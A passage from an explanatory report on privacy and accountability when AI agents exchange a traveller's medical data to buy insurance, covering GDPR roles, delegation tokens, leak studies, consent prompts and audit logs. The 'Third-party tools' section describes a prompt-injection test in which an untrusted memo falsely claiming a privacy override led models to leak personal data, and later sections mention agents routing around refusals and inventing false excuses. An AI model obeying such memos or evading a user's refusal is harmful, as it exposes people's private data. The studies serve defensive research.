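If the insurer's agent forwards only the answers, the underwriter's agent has no way of knowing what the traveller agreed to. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, describe an older remedy called a sticky policy, a set of usage limits that stays attached to data as it moves between organisations. The Berlin file could carry these:

| Item | Value |
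|---|---|
| Purpose | Pricing and running this one policy |
| Limits | No marketing, no profiling, no model training |
| Deletion date | 31 December 2027 at the latest |
| Origin | The traveller, through the assistant, with a link to the signed terms |
| Further recipients | None after the underwriter |

The deletion limit should be a date, because a period such as "one year" could start again at each recipient. The limits should also cover whatever a recipient works out from the file, since a risk score can reveal a heart condition. Information-flow control is designed for this. It labels each value, copies the label to anything computed from it, and blocks labelled data from going where the policy doesn't allow.

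If the underwriter's agent later wants to send the file to a reinsurer, it should first check several things:

1. The terms allow another recipient, and nobody has withdrawn the permission.
2. The reinsurer's purpose falls within the original one.
3. The reinsurer needs every field in the message.
4. The law allows the transfer to the reinsurer's country.
5. The reinsurer can meet the deletion date and act on an earlier deletion request.

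Software can check dates, fields and the number of recipients, but it can't easily decide whether "fraud research" is part of pricing a policy. The companies should settle such cases beforehand.

### The underwriter's legal role

If the underwriter only calculates prices on the insurer's instructions, it is a processor, and Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract that binds it to those instructions. It needs the insurer's written authorisation before it brings in a processor of its own, called a sub-processor. The insurer can authorise one named company or give a general authorisation. Under a general authorisation, the underwriter must tell the insurer before adding or replacing a sub-processor so that the insurer can object. The sub-processor must accept the same data protection obligations, and the underwriter stays liable to the insurer if the sub-processor fails to meet them.

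The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) that the controller should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor in the chain, however low the risk. The controller also makes the final decision on each sub-processor and must verify its guarantees, checking more where the risk is high. It doesn't have to read every sub-processing contract.

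The insurer has no real chance to object if the underwriter's agent finds a contractor and sends the file a second later. The underwriter could avoid this by restricting its agent to companies the insurer has already accepted.

The opinion also addresses contracts that let a processor depart from its instructions whenever any country's law or a government order requires it. The EDPB accepts that companies may include such a clause, but the clause doesn't release the processor from its GDPR duties or count as an instruction from the controller. For data outside Europe, the clause probably isn't enough on its own to comply with the GDPR. An American order to preserve the Berlin file could therefore still leave the processor with contradictory duties, and the companies should consider this before they sign.

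The underwriter becomes a controller if it decides for itself how to use the file, for example by adding it to its own risk models. *Navigating the increasing complexity of controller-to-controller terms* (Shepherd and Cooper, 2026) points out that the GDPR has no general requirement for a contract between independent controllers. Joint controllers, who decide on the purposes and means together, must divide their responsibilities in an arrangement, and a court can hold either of them liable for all the damage. Many companies therefore declare in their contracts that they are independent, but a court can still find that they are joint controllers.

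Transfer rules can make a contract necessary anyway. The Commission's standard clauses have a version for two controllers, which limits the recipient's purposes and lets data subjects enforce some of the terms. If the underwriter has joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework and received the file under it, the underwriter needs a contract before passing the file to another controller, such as the reinsurer. The reinsurer must promise to use the data only for specified purposes, give it the same level of protection, and tell the underwriter if it can no longer do so. If the GDPR doesn't apply to the underwriter directly, terms like these may be the traveller's main protection.

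### Authority that can only shrink

The agents through which a task and its data pass form a delegation chain. Designers usually want authority to shrink along it, a principle called attenuation. If $P_k$ is the set of permissions at step $k$ and $D_k$ the set of duties, then

$$P_{k+1} \subseteq P_k \quad\text{and}\quad D_{k+1} \supseteq D_k$$

The underwriter's agent might lose the right to see the traveller's country or have to delete the file sooner, but it can't gain a right to use the file for marketing. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves by induction that a chain of such steps never ends with more authority than it began with. The proof assumes that software verifies the credential at every step and that the credential spells out the permissions rather than just giving a name such as "underwriting". If the authority includes a budget, the software must also stop two agents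 from spending the same 180 euros.

Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes a credential that works like this:

1. A trusted server signs a root token, which lists the tools an agent may call and the values it may pass to them.
2. The agent makes an equal or narrower token for the next agent, without contacting the server. The new token can't outlast the old one.
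3. The last agent presents the whole chain and proves that it holds the right cryptographic key.
4. Software in front of the tool checks every step back to the root.

OAuth can already narrow a token, but it must contact the server at each step. It can also record which agents took part, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) stresses that this record doesn't narrow the token. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a similar credential and also checks whether anyone has revoked a step. The checks need not be slow, since *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a version for A2A that took about 0.22 milliseconds per step.

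No standard for this exists yet. Niyikiza's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, is one person's proposal and expires on 17 December 2026. Another draft for the IETF, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), mentions several dozen competing proposals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing at each step as an intuition that a few early sources share. In *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, the credential has an optional field for the purpose of a delegation.

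Like OAuth scopes, these tokens don't control data that an agent already holds. The agent can paste the medical answers into a message to another agent whose token doesn't let it fetch them. Tokens also tend to allow dangerous combinations of actions. For example, a token that lets an agent read documents and send email doesn't stop it from emailing the documents to a stranger.

ODRL has terms for passing a file to a third party, but Lee and Lee point out that they all assume the file moves. Agents often leave the data on its owner's system and send a sub-agent to work on it there, and ODRL can't limit that kind of re-delegation. Lee and Lee propose letting the data's owner limit the fields, actions, purpose and number of further steps. In their example, a sub-agent may read a product code and country of origin to check a customs classification, but may not look up the recipient's name to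 assess risk. They haven't tested the design.

### Leaks that never reach the final answer

A customer or auditor who reads only an agent's final answer can miss what it told other agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. One agent coordinated the work and delegated part of it to another. The paper reports 4,979 usable runs across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

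At least one unneeded field appeared in the final answer in 27.2 per cent of runs, in shared memory in 46.7 per cent, and in the messages between the agents in 68.8 per cent. A single agent doing the same work leaked in 43.2 per cent of its final answers, so delegation reduced leaks in the answers but moved more data through messages and memory. In 41.7 per cent of all runs, unneeded data appeared in a message or in memory but not in the final answer. Since 68.9 per cent of runs had at least one leak, an audit of final answers would miss about 60 per cent of the leaking runs. The paper understates this by giving 41.7 per cent as the share of violations that such an audit would miss.

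The models tested are old, and their leak rates differed widely. Messages leaked in 28.1 per cent of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2 per cent with Mistral Large. The set-up also matters. In a smaller test without attacks, messages leaked in 28 to 35 per cent of runs. The paper attributes the main experiment's higher overall rate to attacks, but its own breakdown shows leaks in 69.3 per cent of that experiment's attack-free runs.

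El Yagoubi and colleagues count any unnecessary sharing of data as a leak, even between two agents in the same system, where no outsider sees it. When the insurer's agent shares more than necessary with the underwriter's agent, it discloses that data to another company.

Filtering the final answer removed 98 per cent of the leaks in it but none of the leaks in messages or memory. In a separate test of 120 scenarios, a program that masked unneeded fields inside messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent. Task success fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent, mostly in cases where the second agent needed the masked data.

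### Third-party tools

The underwriter's agent might also call an outside tool, such as a fraud-checking service. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false claim of authority could make a model put private data into such a call. The model had to draft a product offer and could see an invented person's age, gender, income and occupation. In most sessions, an untrusted memo included a request for these details. The strongest version added a false claim that a compliance lead had overridden the privacy rules.

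The researchers tested five DeepSeek and Claude models under every combination of six levels of pressure and four privacy conditions, for 120 sessions. Half of the sessions leaked, and those copied an average of 3.25 of the four details. With no privacy instruction, 20 of 30 sessions leaked. The strictest instruction banned the details and told the model to disregard such memos, but 8 of 30 sessions still leaked, all from the three Claude models.

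The experiment ran one session per combination, which is too few to rank the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest leak rate, 5 of 24 sessions, but the researchers counted ten of its replies as clean because they contained no readable tool call. The researchers captured the calls before any tool received them, so they measured what the models tried to send.

Dong and colleagues propose a monitor that checks each value in a call against its approved purpose and recipient. In a replay of prepared calls, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three permitted ones. It recognises exact values and a few registered conversions, such as turning an income into a price tier, but would miss a paraphrase.

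### Harmless pieces that add up

A person's private information can leak even when every agent follows its own rules. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three agents. One matches customer numbers to names, another matches the numbers to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. By asking each in turn, someone can learn that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. They can then infer that he is probably worried about his heart, which no agent disclosed.

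They tested 119 scenarios, in which the combined answers revealed either something sensitive or something harmless. The questioner, a Qwen model, started with a correct plan, so the tests come close to a worst case. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents that simply reasoned step by step blocked 34.1 per cent of the sensitive inferences and allowed 65.9 per cent of the harmless ones. They therefore blocked both kinds at the same rate, as they would if they couldn't tell them apart.

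Asking each agent to infer what the questioner wanted raised the blocking rate to 96.6 per cent, but only 52.9 per cent of harmless tasks then succeeded. Letting the agents share their query histories and giving each a veto achieved the best balance, with a blocking rate of 89.9 per cent and a success rate of 69.7 per cent on harmless tasks.

A hospital could run such a vote among its own agents. If the insurer, the underwriter and a pharmacy ran one, they would have to exchange records of who had asked about the traveller, which would create a new flow of personal data. A simpler precaution is to give each company a different reference number, because John's records are easy to join only if they share one. Of the mechanisms Lahjouji and Colaco surveyed, only information-flow control covers both leakage by combination and inference across sessions.

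### The risk over four handovers

Suppose the file goes from the assistant to the insurer, then to the underwriter, a reinsurer and the reinsurer's data contractor. If each of the four handovers has a 5 per cent chance of a leak, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^4 = 1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.185$$

or about 18.5 per cent. To keep the total at 5 per cent, each handover would need a leak rate of about 1.3 per cent.

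Leaks at real handovers may not be independent, because agents built on the same model may fail on the same file. The total could range from 5 per cent, if all four always failed together, to 20 per cent, if no two ever did. *AgentLeak* shows strong clustering between channels within a run. If leaks in answers, messages and memory had been independent, about 88 per cent of runs would have had at least one. The actual figure was 68.9 per cent, and every run with a memory leak also had a leak in another channel. Some of this clustering comes from pooling models that leak rarely with models that leak often.

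The 5 per cent may also change from one handover to the next, because every later agent has more to leak if the insurer's agent forwards appointments that it should have removed. A filter is more useful at the first handover than at the fourth, since no later agent can leak appointments that the assistant never sends.

### Defaults for onward transfer

A builder has to decide what an agent does when a task seems to need another company and the terms don't mention one.

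| Default | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No onward transfer without fresh permission | The traveller's side can refuse each new recipient | The purchase stops until someone answers, and repeated requests get careless answers |
| Only recipients named in the original terms | One decision covers the whole purchase | The insurer must reveal its suppliers and can't switch quickly |
| Only the least sensitive fields, one step further, for the same purpose (Lee and Lee) | A careless sub-agent has little to leak | An underwriter can't price medical cover without medical answers |
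| The data stays put and the next agent sends questions | Fewer copies to delete | The owner's system must answer every time, and many small questions can reveal the whole file |

For the Berlin purchase, the terms should name the underwriter and forbid sharing the file with anyone else. The traveller then makes one decision, before the insurer has the file and while refusing is still easy. If the insurer later wants to add a reinsurer, its agent should need new permission, and the policy should continue on the old terms if permission is refused.

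## Asking a person and recording who decided

If the insurer wants to add a reinsurer after the sale, somebody has to give its agent permission. The assistant may also need an answer from a person before it sends anything. A2A doesn't specify when an agent must ask a person, so the builders of both agents have to decide when each agent asks, whom it asks, and what it does while it waits.

### Who can answer which question

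The traveller can decide whether to disclose their own medical conditions, pay more or give up on this insurer. They can't settle a legal question, such as whether the transfer to the underwriter has a valid basis. That question should go to the company that runs the agent, which can consult lawyers. If the insurer needs the partner's consent, only the partner can give it.

Even a traveller who knows the partner well has different things to lose. If the insurer learns that the partner has had depression, the traveller gets a policy and the partner may pay more for insurance years later. The law lets some people decide for others, such as parents for young children, but it doesn't normally give partners that power. If the traveller writes "my partner is fine with it", the assistant has only the traveller's word that the partner consented. Asking the partner directly could reveal a trip the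 partner doesn't know about. If the purchase can go through without the partner's details, the assistant should withhold them without asking anyone.

Consent also doesn't end a company's duties. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agents, says organisations must be open about how they use personal data, even with people they have no direct relationship with. It adds that explicit consent may be hard to get unless people have a genuine choice. A traveller doesn't have a genuine choice if they can't get any quote without agreeing to let the medication list be used for marketing.

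### When to interrupt

A simple rule is to ask when the expected harm of a wrongful disclosure exceeds the cost of interrupting:

$$p \times H > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the disclosure is wrongful, $H$ is the harm if it is, and $c$ is the cost of the interruption. In an invented example, sending the medication list has a 2 per cent chance of being wrongful, and the harm would be 2,000 euros. The expected harm is 40 euros, so an interruption that costs 3 euros is worth it. If the harm would be only 50 euros, the expected harm is 1 euro, so the assistant should proceed without asking.

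The rule applies to disclosures that the task needs but that may be unlawful. If the assistant knows that a disclosure is unlawful, it should withhold the data, however small the expected harm. The expected harm has to include harm to the partner or the sister, or the rule will favour the assistant's owner.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised a simulated assistant, and those who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At 20 euros an hour, that time is worth about 4 cents. Most of the 3 euros for each request therefore has to represent the delay to the purchase and the attention that the request takes away from the next one.

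The rule also assumes that the person would catch every wrongful disclosure. If they catch only a share $q$, asking prevents $q \times p \times H$ of harm. In the 40-euro example, asking stops being worthwhile once the traveller catches fewer than 7.5 per cent of wrongful disclosures. The assistant should then withhold the data or follow a fixed rule that somebody has thought about in advance, rather than send the data by default.

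### Why the chance is hard to estimate

If the possible harm is 2,000 euros and the cost is 3 euros, the break-even chance is 0.15 per cent. A builder would need about 2,000 independent test episodes without a leak to show that the assistant's leak rate is below that.

The model's own confidence is a weak guide to when it should ask the user. Yan used Claude Sonnet 5 to sort 120 software tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, and then simulated a rule that banned one kind of action. The rule missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped. Referring low-confidence cases to the user reduced the share missed only to 11 per cent, and raised the share of harmless tools held up from 4 to 7 per cent. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, but the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

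The harm is no easier to estimate. A medication list might sit unread for seven years, or it might reach the traveller's employer.

Disclosures that nobody can take back deserve a lower threshold. The insurer can refund a premium, but it can't undo learning a diagnosis. Even if $H$ already includes the lasting harm, there are two other reasons to lower the threshold. Waiting keeps both options open, and an assistant that underestimates the risk can't correct the damage later, as it could with a reversible action. A builder could set the threshold at 1 euro of expected harm for medical data and keep it at 3 euros for a seat preference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, similarly suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation where an action is hard to undo.

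### What people do with requests

Yan's experiment involved 113 American adults who didn't work in the software industry. The assistant took 18 actions in a simulated day, including seven that went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Some participants decided whether to approve each action. Others saw only the actions a model referred to them. The rest first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

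People who had to decide on every action themselves approved 40 per cent of the seven extra actions. Those helped by the model approved 46 per cent, although the model had referred all seven to them. Participants who had written their own rules approved 67 per cent of the extra actions they were asked about. They had decided little in advance, since 114 of their 140 rules just said "ask".

Not every approval was a mistake. In the group that approved everything, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. The 67 per cent leaves out people who had chosen "never", and some participants joined the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. But that omission doesn't explain the whole difference. When everyone is included, the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 people who wrote rules and 12 of the 34 who approved each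 action. People in every group felt highly in control, so a builder can't use that feeling as evidence that approval works.

Professionals also tire of approving requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect. These reports show how approval can fail, but they can't show how often it does. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than preference. Software that learns from past approvals, as ARIEL does, could therefore mistake approvals given out of fatigue for consent.

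A company could employ reviewers instead. Lee and Lee estimate that a central pool would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participants, depending mainly on how often participants submit drafts. Their simulation assumes that each approver handles 20 reviews per period. The drafts are data-sharing policies, which change much less often than agents send messages. If each customer's assistant had five doubtful disclosures a day and a reviewer could properly review 20 a day, the company would need one reviewer for every four customers.

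Lee and Lee would cap each reviewer's workload and publish the length of the queue, so that a shortage of reviewers causes visible delays instead of careless approvals. In their simulation, letting participants review their own drafts removes most of the central review work. For a consumer assistant, self-review would send the requests back to the traveller.

### Grouped requests, standing permissions and time limits

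| Way of asking | Advantage | Weakness | Use in the Berlin purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate request for each item | The traveller can judge each one in context | Many requests get careless answers | An unexpected question about an exact diagnosis |
| One grouped request | One interruption, with the combined picture in view | An odd item can slip through in a long list | All the answers needed for the quote |
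| A standing permission or ban | No interruption in the cases it settles | It may not fit a new situation | Never send appointment records to a seller |
| A time limit on any approval | Old approvals don't build up | A short limit causes more requests, and no limit recalls a copy | Approval ends when the purchase does |

For this purchase, the best choice is probably one grouped request and a few standing bans. The request should name the insurer, the underwriter, the exact answers to be shared and the deletion date, and it should let the traveller withhold one answer and still share the rest. It should also show what the insurer already knows, because harmless facts can become sensitive when combined. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that applies this idea by linking each request to the combined consequences of earlier actions.

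Standing bans are safer than standing permissions because an unsuitable permission can expose a secret, while an unsuitable ban usually just loses a sale. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules blocked 31 extra actions without any further decision. But only 16 of the 140 rules were "never" rules, so a builder should offer sensible bans as defaults rather than expect people to write them.

A refusal should cover the information as well as the request. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue another way, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. If the traveller refuses to share the appointments, the assistant shouldn't reconstruct them from the calendar or through a series of yes-or-no answers. The assistant should also treat silence as a refusal, even if the insurer's agent warns that the quote is about to expire.

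### What to tell the insurer in the meantime

While the assistant waits, the insurer's agent will ask why. If the assistant replies that it can't discuss the traveller's heart attack, it reveals the heart attack. Some of the models that Lee and Lee tested made this mistake.

A pause can reveal the secret too. Suppose 10 per cent of customers have been in hospital recently, and their assistants stop to ask in 80 per cent of cases. Other customers' assistants stop in 5 per cent of cases. When the insurer's agent sees a pause, the chance that this customer has been in hospital is

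$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

so the pause has raised it from 10 to 64 per cent. To avoid this, the assistant has to decide whether to pause from the type of question, before it looks at the answer. If it asks the traveller about hospital stays, it should do so for everyone, including travellers who have never been in one.

A fixed message is enough: "I am checking what I may send and will reply by 15:00." A program that hasn't seen the records can send it. The message is true, so the assistant doesn't need a false excuse like those agents invented in *Trilemma*. The message shouldn't say whom the assistant is asking, because "I am waiting for the partner's consent" reveals that the records mention a partner.

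Two agents can't resolve a conflict between their rules if neither says which rule it is following. The assistant can safely cite a rule that applies to every customer, such as the GDPR's requirement to limit personal data to what the purpose requires, but it shouldn't cite one that applies only because of something private. If it cited the rules on children's data, for example, the insurer would learn that there is a child.

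### Who answers for the outcome

An agent can't pay damages or appear before a regulator. The ICO's January report states that agents aren't legal entities and shouldn't count as such, and that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal data. The ICO presented the report as early thinking, not guidance, but has since repeated the point more firmly. In October its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on advertising, adds that a company can't transfer its responsibility by having an agent do the work, and needs evidence about its suppliers beyond labels and contractual assurances.

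In March, Britain's competition, financial and communications regulators joined the ICO in concluding that existing rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection apply to agents (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO plans a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which it will take into account when it enforces the law.

The Berlin purchase is outside the ICO's jurisdiction, but the EU's GDPR leads to a similar conclusion, since an agent can't be a controller. In the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, the law professor Ana Beduschi argues that as agents become more autonomous, oversight should shift from individual interventions to monitoring the whole system, with the power to stop it. Yan's results support her argument, since people asked to approve each action still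 approved many that the task didn't need.

The traveller's click on "approve" matters if it was an informed choice about the traveller's own data. It doesn't excuse the company for hiding the underwriter, and it can't serve as the partner's consent. The ICO doubts that members of the public have the knowledge to govern an agent without help, and places much of the responsibility for governing it on suppliers.

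Contract law separately determines whether the agents' deal binds their principals. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which applies to purchases by AI agents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Section 14, as enacted in Minnesota (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Automated Transactions*), allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Under UETA, the traveller therefore couldn't escape a contract just because nobody had read it. Other law determines the contract's terms.

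Section 14 doesn't settle whether the assistant had authority to agree. Suppose it accepts a premium of 220 euros despite the limit of 180. *Contracting by agent*, an article on Mondaq, treats it as an open question when earlier delegation and the agent's later conduct together amount to the principal's assent. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of conference slides, points to apparent authority, under which the insurer could argue that it reasonably trusted an agent using the traveller's account. The slides also mention a UETA rule that can let people out of a contract they made by mistake if they had no chance to correct it, but that rule fits badly when the assistant made the mistake. A US Senate bill, S. 5051, would let people appoint agents to deal with online platforms for them, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) finds that the bill leaves open when such an agent can bind its user.

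Even a binding contract wouldn't settle the privacy dispute. UETA doesn't govern a German customer's consent under the GDPR, and a clause that nobody read is unlikely to count as explicit consent to share medical data.

### What the record must contain

If the medication list later turns up in an advertising database, somebody has to work out who sent what and why. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* explains that organisations must also be able to demonstrate their compliance with British data protection law. In its latest call for evidence, which closed on 20 November, the ICO asked companies about tamper-evident logs that record an agent's identity beside its actions, and about audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) lists these among 30 requests.

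To reconstruct the decision about the appointments and medical conditions, an investigator would need roughly the following:

| Entry | In the Berlin purchase |
|---|---|
| Request | What the insurer's agent asked for, when, and the reason it gave |
| Rules | Each rule that the assistant applied, with its version and date; the claimed Indian law, marked "unverified" |
| Software | The assistant's identity, its company, and the model and settings in use |
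| Decision | The traveller approved the conditions; a standing ban blocked the appointments |
| Screen | The exact wording and options that the traveller saw |
| Disclosure | The fields sent, how coarse they were, the recipient, and a hash of the message |
| Terms | The purpose, the deletion date and the underwriter's name |
| Later events | Any withdrawal of permission, and the insurer's confirmation of deletion |

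The screen entry is easy to forget, but without it the record shows only that the traveller approved something, not whether the request mentioned the underwriter. The record can also include the agent's stated reason, as *Anumati*'s does.

A complete record conflicts with the duty to minimise data. A log that copies every message becomes another medical file, which remains after the insurer deletes the original. A list of withheld items can be just as revealing if one entry reads "couples' counselling". An audit trail that shows whose data the assistant used must also identify the sister, who never dealt with it. But if the trail left her out, she would find it hard to learn that the assistant had read her message, or to object.

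The log can usually store field names and decisions without the values. A salted hash of a message lets an investigator check whether a copy someone produces later matches what the assistant sent. The company can store the salt separately, with tighter access, and delete it once the deadline for claims has passed. After that, nobody can use the hash to guess or prove the contents. Where a dispute might depend on the exact words, the traveller can keep the full message on their own phone. A company that stores every transcript centrally may later receive a court order to preserve them, as OpenAI did.
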